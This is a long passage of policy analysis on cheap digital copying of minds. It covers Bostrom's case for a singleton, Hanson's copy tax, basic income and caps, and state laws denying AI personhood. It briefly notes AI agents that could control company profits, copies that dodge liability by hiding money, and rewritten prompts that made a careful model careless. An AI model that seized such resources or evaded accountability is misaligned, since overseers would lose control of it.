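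Disequilibrium explains small families, but not why people dance or tell jokes. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors also did things with no obvious use, and selection had far longer to work on them. One explanation is that such behavior is a display that is hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get fit mates. A poem or a lavish party may likewise advertise intelligence, wealth or good allies. If future minds also need to advertise, art and play might survive as useful ways to do it.

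Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on costly display to preserve human-like values. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which digital minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Checking a mind's qualities directly may also take fewer resources than display. Lenders already look at bank statements instead of wristwatches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some displays are also not worth preserving. Bostrom suggests that future signals might resemble a toad's croak more than a nightingale's song. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth.

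Exact copying strengthens the point about direct checks, because a client who has hired one copy of a lawyer already knows what the next copy can do. Display would keep its value mainly for qualities that differ between copies or change over time, such as loyalty to a new partner, so courtship and friendship might survive among uploads better than poetry would.

### Would efficient work be pleasant?

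Workers without art or play might still be happy, a possibility Bostrom (2014) discusses in a passage of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* He warns against imagining how we would feel in an upload's place. Surveys find that most people are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but we can infer little about uploads from this, because engineers could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The owners of capital would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

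A small difference would settle the choice. If a million copies each do $4,000 worth of work a year, a mood that raises output by 1 per cent is worth $40 million a year to their owner.

Most people are cheerful, which suggests that cheerfulness was useful to our ancestors. Bostrom suspects that it may have been useful as a signal that a person was healthy, popular and confident of the future. An employer who can check these things directly doesn't need the signal. Happy workers might also waste energy, or have creative ideas that employers don't want. In the worst case Bostrom imagines, a worker runs on a steep treadmill, and her next break will come in 49 years, when she dies. In the best case, the most productive state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", and uploads work happily in mountain palaces that cost almost nothing to simulate. He claims only that we do not know which outcome to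 expect. He would therefore want somebody to keep the power to intervene, and he would give workers a way to end lives that had become worse than nothing.

Some evidence supports the happier version. Hanson, answering Alexander on Overcoming Bias, says that the gains from taking breaks don't seem to depend much on motivation. If so, owners could not remove the need for rest by making workers more motivated. He adds that our mental faculties all arose because they helped our ancestors compete in some setting, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start again. This is a good argument about early uploads, when engineers understand little of what they are changing. It is weaker for AI, which starts from a different design. It also doesn't show that a useful break must be pleasant. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls it implausible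 that any law of nature makes productive people happy.

Consciousness could survive for a similar reason. If it does something useful in the human brain, or is a by-product of something useful, selection will keep it until a more efficient substitute appears, which Bostrom thinks might happen. An AI could pursue an explicit list of goals without needing pleasure or pain, and uploads might change themselves step by step until they no longer resembled brains. AI workers already write contracts, though they are not built like human brains. Either that work does not require consciousness or these systems have some, and nobody knows which.

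### Three questions about the copies

Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex combines Bostrom's two scenarios. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football practice. Replacing each of these people with a program raises profits. In the end, banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which sell only to one another. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land. The economy in Korinek's model doesn't need human customers either.

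Alexander sees an economy of uploads as a step towards this outcome. He expects employers to use stimulants, and he also worries about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. A boss who controlled the stimulation could make a worker want nothing except the task in front of her. He sees almost no interesting difference between such workers and machines.

Bostrom mixes up three questions when he doubts whether the copies would be conscious: whether they are conscious, whether their lives are good for them, and whether they value what humans value. The answers can differ.

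| | Conscious? | A good life for the one living it? | Human values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's rented modules | No, by assumption | Nobody is living it | No |
| Worker on the treadmill | Yes | No | Possibly, if she longs for rest and love |
| Joyfully eager worker | Yes | By her own account | Few besides work |
| Alexander's wireheaded upload | Probably, if ordinary uploads are | Pleasant, but somebody else controls the pleasure | No |
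| Hanson's uploads | Hanson assumes so | Hanson thinks so | Many, with more stress on work |

A wireheaded upload still runs on an emulated human brain, so if uploads are conscious at all, she probably is too. Alexander's objection is to what she wants. He grants that a world where everybody loves working 18 hours a day is hard to fault if happiness is all that counts. He would still defend his own values, though he admits they are provincial and arbitrary.

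Hanson complains that Alexander finds value only in leisure, sex and wandering thoughts, and says that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he compares critics of the uploads' future to parents thinking of disowning a child. He says such parents should first study the child's life closely, but he would not call them wrong if they still felt the same.

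The two men therefore agree more than their tone suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement depends on how far engineers could alter an emulated brain. If Alexander's version came true, it could still be acceptable to someone who judges a life only by how it feels, but not to someone who cares about love or art for their own sake.

### Extinct, or outnumbered

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which eudaemonic agents could lose out in competition. They could lose everything they own and die out, as the Beths do when the clans rent their machines. Or they could keep what they have while others grow faster, and become an ever smaller fraction of the population. He calls this second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

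However, Bostrom recognizes elsewhere in the paper that eudaemonic agents can gain resources even as their share of the economy shrinks. If they own all of an economy of 100 units, and later own a tenth of an economy of 5,000, their resources have grown fivefold. He mentions that property-owning robots without feelings might have this effect. He mainly fears the loss of resources that nobody owns yet, such as other solar systems, which would go to whoever arrived first.

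### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom considers two remedies: preventing non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or changing the conditions that make them successful. He rejects the first as a main strategy. Uploads could check each copy for errors, but nobody could foresee every effect of learning, growing up or adding new abilities. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and copy themselves if it helped them multiply. The remaining option is to use laws, taxes and subsidies to let eudaemonic agents prosper.

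Bostrom doubts that it would be enough for people who value such lives to spend their own money on them. More productive rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or lobby for unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents' values might also drift over the generations. And their long-term survival is a public good, which everybody can enjoy without paying. Suppose a million people would each value that survival at $10, and a fund could secure it for $1 million. They would all gain if each gave $1. But if each dollar secures only a millionth of the result, a donor's own dollar brings them a benefit worth only a thousandth of a cent.

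A government could collect the money, but it would have to compete with other governments. Suppose two countries start out equal. One puts everything into growth and doubles its economy every month, as the Annas doubled their numbers. The other subsidizes art and leisure, which slows its doubling time to 1.1 months. After a year the second country has about a third of their combined output, and after five years about 2 per cent. Bostrom adds that a country which foresaw this might cut its subsidies at once. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain them, because it would have no outside competitors.

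Farming is a precedent. Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers but could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, probably against the wishes of most people at the start.

### Alliances, treaties and distance

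Bostrom raises a difficulty for his own argument. If a general war over resources broke out, eudaemonic agents would not all be on one side. Coalitions would bid for allies, and minds able to bind themselves permanently might make promises that no human politician can. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning coalition, which would have to protect them forever. Plants and animals cannot negotiate like this, and when two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually dies out.

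Bostrom calls this route a detour, because the winning coalition would itself be a singleton, and agreeing to form one without a war would be cheaper and safer. This reply is consistent only because he defines a singleton so broadly that it includes a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a moral code that enforces itself. Under that definition, his conclusion comes close to saying that only coordination strong enough to control competition can control it. It does not follow that the world needs a central authority.

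Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which two countries could sign a treaty that AI systems enforce indefinitely, provided each could verify that the other's military and police machines obeyed it. They could agree to protect eudaemonic agents and remain rivals in everything else. Verification may be the hard part. Assadi recalls a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, in which entrants had to write inspection software that looked harmless but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

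Distance or strong defences might also make coordination unnecessary. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. But a fixed advantage only delays a rival that keeps growing faster. If an attacker needed 100 times the defender's resources, the faster country in the example above would have them after about six years. The defender is permanently safe only if growth ends before the attacker has enough resources, or if no amount would be enough. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are very easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. No one knows how war between stars would go.

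Good defences protect what eudaemonic agents already hold, but these agents would have to compete for a share of unclaimed space. Christiano thinks they could, arguing that selection favours patience. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The Beths could put off their extra leisure for a year, match the Annas' growth, and relax once no hardware was left to claim.

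This would work only if the Beths still wanted leisure after a year without it and nobody could take their machines when they relaxed. A reader of *Why might the future be good?* objected that minds with stable long-term values may be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. As a partial safeguard against changing values, Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint an unchanged copy of herself to oversee her, with authority to undo changes that made her worse.

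Patience also fails against rivals who want only to expand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls them locusts in his talk "Can goodness compete?" (2025). A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and a competitor who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would fall behind. Ordinary competitors can agree to slow down because waste hurts them all, but locusts lose nothing they care about, so others must prevent them from arising or contain them by force. This case best supports Bostrom's argument because nobody can bargain with locusts.

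It is less clear whether locusts would ever exist. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) predicts that ruthless agents would win a Malthusian contest among minds drawn at random from all possible designs. But it notes that high computing costs and reliance on earlier designs limit developers to a tiny fraction of the possible designs, which makes an accidental locust less likely. These limits are less reassuring about milder losses, since in Pilgrim's market for arithmetic, rewriting a few prompts was enough to make a careful model careless.

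Assadi roughly calculates the chance that competition leads to a future almost nobody would have chosen. Suppose you give a 70 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 70 per cent chance that strong coordination then also fails, and a 50 per cent chance that defence then offers no strong advantage. Multiplying these gives about a one in four chance of such a future, if nothing else can prevent it. Assadi leaves open whether it would be bad.

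Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Forethought adds that after advanced AI arrives, a dictator might not need to watch or punish anyone, because he could design citizens who approved of him. Such a regime could eliminate the values Bostrom wants to protect even without competition.

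## Proposals to limit copying or share its proceeds

Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could keep competition from eliminating the values he cared about. Most proposals for dealing with cheap copying are less ambitious. They would have governments pay people an income, limit the number of copies, tax copies, or reserve some property for humans. All of these depend on an authority that can count copies and enforce the rules on their owners, and several fail if a rival country refuses to join.

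### A guaranteed income for every copy

A universal basic income, which a government pays to everyone out of taxes, is a common proposal for dealing with unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers what would happen if digital minds and humans had an equal claim to this income. If the economy doubles in a year while the number of copies doubles every month, there are 4,096 times as many copies at the end of the year, and output per copy falls to 1/2,048 of what it was.

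In a population of both humans and copies, the problem goes unnoticed for a while. Suppose a country with 10 million humans and 10,000 copies pays out $100 billion a year in equal stipends, from a fund that grows with the economy.

| Months | Copies | Yearly stipend, humans and copies | Yearly stipend, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $9,990 | $10,000 |
| 6 | 640,000 | $13,290 | $14,140 |
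| 12 | 41 million | $3,925 | $20,000 |
| 18 | 2.6 billion | $107 | $28,280 |

For the first six months the policy looks like a success. The outcome in the last row could not happen if each copy cost $4,000 a year to run and had no other income, because copying would stop being profitable after about a year. The stipend would then settle near a copy's running cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. If the copies earned enough to cover their running costs, the whole stipend would be profit for whoever controlled them, and making more copies would be worthwhile until the stipend had fallen almost to zero.

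Paying according to need would be worse for humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a government could support 120 times as much life by spending that energy on digital minds.

A government could share the proceeds of copying only with humans, so that making more copies would not shrink each person's share. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states already treat their own citizens more generously than poorer foreigners, but also that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. The claim that we owe more to members of our own community would not justify excluding copies either, since copies who work as our assistants and advisers might belong to that community more than strangers on the other side of the world do.

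Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is to give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. If the economy grew a millionfold, the human share would be 100 times everything the world produces today. This arrangement would be hard to maintain because digital minds would vastly outnumber humans and could vote to change it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same.

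Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's loyalties in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers must choose some preferences for the minds they build, because there is no natural default. This reply works for AI but not for uploads, who already have their own preferences.

### Endowments and caps

To test whether limits on copying would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or the government might issue a fixed number of permits. If such rules would be acceptable for humans, they may also be acceptable for digital minds.

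Requiring makers to endow each copy would protect the copy better than it would protect other workers' wages. Suppose a copy costs $4,000 a year to run and safe investments pay 5 per cent, so an endowment of $80,000 covers the copy's costs forever. If the maker collects the copy's wages in return, a wage of $4,000 gives the maker the same 5 per cent as any other investment. Makers will therefore keep copying until wages fall to $4,000, just as they would without the rule. Requiring $120,000 would raise that floor to $6,000. If wages later fell further, the endowment would still support the copy, unless hardware rents rose beyond what it could cover. To enforce the rule, data centres would have to refuse to run any copy without proof of an endowment.

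A cap keeps wages higher. In the contract lawyer example, with an elasticity of 1.5, unrestricted copying lowers the wage from $120,000 to $4,510. If the government allows only 80,000 copies alongside the 20,000 human lawyers, the wage falls to about $41,000. A permit to run one copy is then worth about $36,500 a year. If the government gives the permits away, their holders collect $2.9 billion a year and have a strong incentive to lobby against issuing more. If it auctions them each year, it collects nearly twice the $1.6 billion that the human lawyers lose.

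Elections need a separate rule, because otherwise the side that could afford the most copies would win. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates of herself might have to share her vote with them. A woman with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. The rule would stop people from winning elections by paying for copies, but it would also leave copies who have grown apart from their original with almost no voting power.

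### Hanson's tax on copies

In 1994, Hanson advised that politicians who felt pressure to act should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose. In the lawyer example, a tax of about $36,500 per copy leads to the same wage and revenue as auctioning 80,000 permits. But if hardware became almost free, the permits would still limit copies to 80,000, while the tax would allow about 99,000.

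Hanson expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but faster than in a world without uploads. He also doubted that politicians would identify the losers correctly. In a footnote, he conceded that the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. In the example, a copy who lives on $4,510 pays eight times that amount to compensate people who used to earn $120,000.

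That is less bad than it looks, because copying would push her pay down to $4,510 even without the tax. The clients bear the tax by paying higher fees. The tax also prevents about 2.6 million copies from being made. Whether that counts against it depends on whether we have any reason to create people who would be glad to be alive.

Hanson thought it might be unwise to tax uploads especially heavily or treat them as property, because segregated groups are more likely to rebel. He expected that a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country developed them. By then, better computers would make the change more sudden and give the first few uploads a larger lead over everyone else.

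Hanson also warned that people might make copies in secret. In the capped market, 1,000 hidden copies would lower the lawyers' pay by less than 1 per cent, but a government that ran millions of them would lower it much more.

### Do property rights already limit copying?

Some people who favour legal freedoms for AI agents think that secure property rights would provide most of the needed limit on copying. As resources become scarce, their prices rise and adding another copy becomes less profitable. They also point out that steady growth in the human population would eventually exhaust resources too, though more slowly than copying would.

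If each copy covers its own costs, new copies bid up the rent of computers until another copy could not earn enough to pay it, and copying stops. By then, the copies who rent their computers have only what they need to keep running, which is a Malthusian condition. Property rights therefore limit the population without keeping its members out of poverty. They do protect people who own computers or land, who get richer as rents rise, even while their share of total wealth shrinks.

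The argument is weaker when the maker profits and somebody else pays. If a company earns $500 from launching a copy that later needs $3,000 of public support, high prices do not discourage the company, because it does not pay them. Requiring the company to provide an endowment for the copy would discourage it. Alternatively, the law could let copies own property and make contracts but give them no claim to housing or cash. Taxpayers would then owe nothing, but they would have to accept the deletion of copies who could not pay their rent.

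### Korinek's three options

Korinek attributes the danger for humans to scarce resources in fixed supply. His slides list three responses: giving humans a regular subsistence income, creating a "human reservation" that gives them restricted property rights, and steering technological progress.

The income could come from the tax on land rent discussed earlier. Technology might also reduce the amount each person needs.

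A reservation would stop humans from losing their land by selling it to machines, as he and Stiglitz feared they might. Owners could still sign very long leases or borrow against their future rent, so the law would have to restrict those too. The protection would also have to last, and American Indian reservations are a discouraging precedent. In 1887, Congress began to divide them into individual plots and open the rest to settlers, and by 1934 tribes had lost about two-thirds of their land.

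Steering means encouraging inventions that make human workers more useful, or food and housing cheaper, over inventions that only replace people. In Trammell and Korinek's example of robots and equipment, wages rise only if the technology that helps human workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. Officials would have to guess which inventions would help, and companies in other countries could develop the ones they discouraged.

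### Who receives an AI worker's earnings in 2026

As of December 2026, four American states deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties under the law. Idaho acted first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) prohibits granting personhood to AI, but companies that the state recognized before July 2022 keep theirs. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) includes organizations in its definition of a person but excludes AI. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. Tennessee followed in April 2026, and according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, its definition of a person excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine.

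These laws block ownership indirectly, since something without legal rights cannot own property. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would forbid it explicitly, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). None of the three has become law. Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma is not among the four states with a law. Eger's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* (2026) reported that most of the state's AI bills had stalled.

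The laws may not be permanent. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a court to strike down Utah's law, which also covers animals, as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws expires or requires a scientific review, and suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

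Other countries have mostly relied on existing law, which treats software as something people own. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but in 2020 it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent cannot name an AI system as the inventor, and that owning the system did not by itself entitle its owner to the patent.

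The four state laws change little, because AI had no rights in those states before. AI Frontiers expects their main effect to be preventing judges from recognizing such rights. The laws keep AI workers from owning their earnings, which still go to the companies that operate them. They do not direct any of this money to people whose wages fall. Whether those people receive any depends on taxes and on who holds shares in the companies.

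A company is a legal person and can own land, but according to AI Frontiers, the laws do not address whether AI agents can run one. Shareholders would still own a company run by agents, but the agents could decide how to spend its profits, a problem Korinek called machine agency rents.

Uploads are a harder case. Tennessee's definition excludes any software program, so it would seem to exclude an emulated human brain. Hanson's contract lawyer might have no right to her wages there and no way to own an endowment. A human trustee might hold one for her, as trustees in the United States already do for pets. In Idaho and Utah, a court would have to decide whether an upload counts as AI.

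AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and sign contracts could make them easier to hold accountable. Suppose an agent could gain $500 by breaking a contract but would lose a $2,000 deposit if caught. It has a reason to keep the contract if the chance of being caught is more than one in four. Copying weakens this incentive, because the agent could keep its money in one copy and send another, with no money, to break the rules. In 1994 Hanson suggested holding all copies of an upload responsible for what any of them did and letting them insure one another. Owning property would also let AI systems accumulate wealth, which is the danger in Korinek's model, so a law that allowed it would probably need to limit how much they could own.

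### When governments no longer need workers

Every plan to share the proceeds depends on the government remaining willing to share them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the work and the fighting, governments lose this reason to serve their citizens, even if elections continue.

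Workers would also lose their strongest threat, since a general strike would barely reduce output in an economy like Restrepo's. Companies that use AI could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. The tax on those companies would become harder to defend as more people came to depend on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have little say in how the economy develops, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities such as food and energy. Paying people a stipend prevents absolute disempowerment only while the payments last, and does little to give them a say in how the economy develops.

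*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI systems process, compares this future to states that live off oil. It argues that a government with oil money has less reason to care for its citizens, and it names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is overstated for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. Their citizens mainly lack political power. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, saves much of its oil income in a public fund. The comparison therefore gives some support to the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still depend on workers.

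The treatment of pensioners gives some reason to hope that democracies would share the proceeds of AI with people who no longer earn a wage. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. People living on taxes from AI would still be able to vote. But if copies could vote too, humans could not count on them for the support that younger voters give pensioners, since no copy expects to become human.

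*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause, or a few years in which AI could do only some jobs, would give people time to demand protection while employers and governments still needed them. But the basic argument does not depend on this assumption. If machines eventually replace workers, the incentive to protect people weakens whether it takes ten years or fifty. How much that matters depends on how well constitutions, habits and voters protect people without that incentive, which no country has tested.

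### One country or many

Employers of human workers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, but most of these obligations do not apply to AI workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists this among the reasons companies will prefer AI. A minimum wage for copies would remove some of the advantage, but a company that owns its AI workers would be paying the wage to itself. The law would have to set a minimum price for the work and collect the difference, which would amount to Hanson's tax.

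Uploads who own themselves could receive a real minimum wage if it were based on output instead of clock time. A copy who runs at ten times human speed does ten hours' work in one, so a minimum of $15 an hour would come to $1.50 for each hour of work. If the law instead set a minimum of $30,000 for a lawyer's normal yearly output, and the elasticity of demand were 1.5, clients would hire 160,000 lawyers. Each job would pay a copy about $25,500 more than her running costs, and many more copies would want these jobs than could get them. Clans might secretly refund part of their fees to clients to win the work.

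If only one country does this, its clients can buy contracts for a fraction of the price from a country without the rule, because a contract can be sent as a file. The country could tax legal work that its residents buy abroad, or refuse to enforce contracts drafted by unlicensed lawyers. But it could not easily tax the cheap work that goes into other goods, such as a car designed by foreign copies.

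| Measure | One country alone | Rivals that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Income for humans from land rent | Can work, because land cannot move abroad | No agreement needed |
| Cap or tax on copies | Copies move abroad unless the country also taxes imported work | Works if each side can check the other's data centres |
| Endowment for each copy | Makers launch their copies elsewhere | Works if countries also agree on the amount |
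| Minimum wage for copies | Protects jobs that must be done locally, such as nursing | Countries with cheap electricity may want a lower minimum |

An agreement among rival countries would be hard to keep, because a country that broke it could win the others' customers. Inspectors could not easily count copies, which may last only an hour, but they could count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use. These checks would catch a country running hundreds of millions of extra copies more easily than one running a few thousand. Better software would let the same chips run more copies every year, so the countries would have to keep lowering the limit on chips to hold the number of copies steady.
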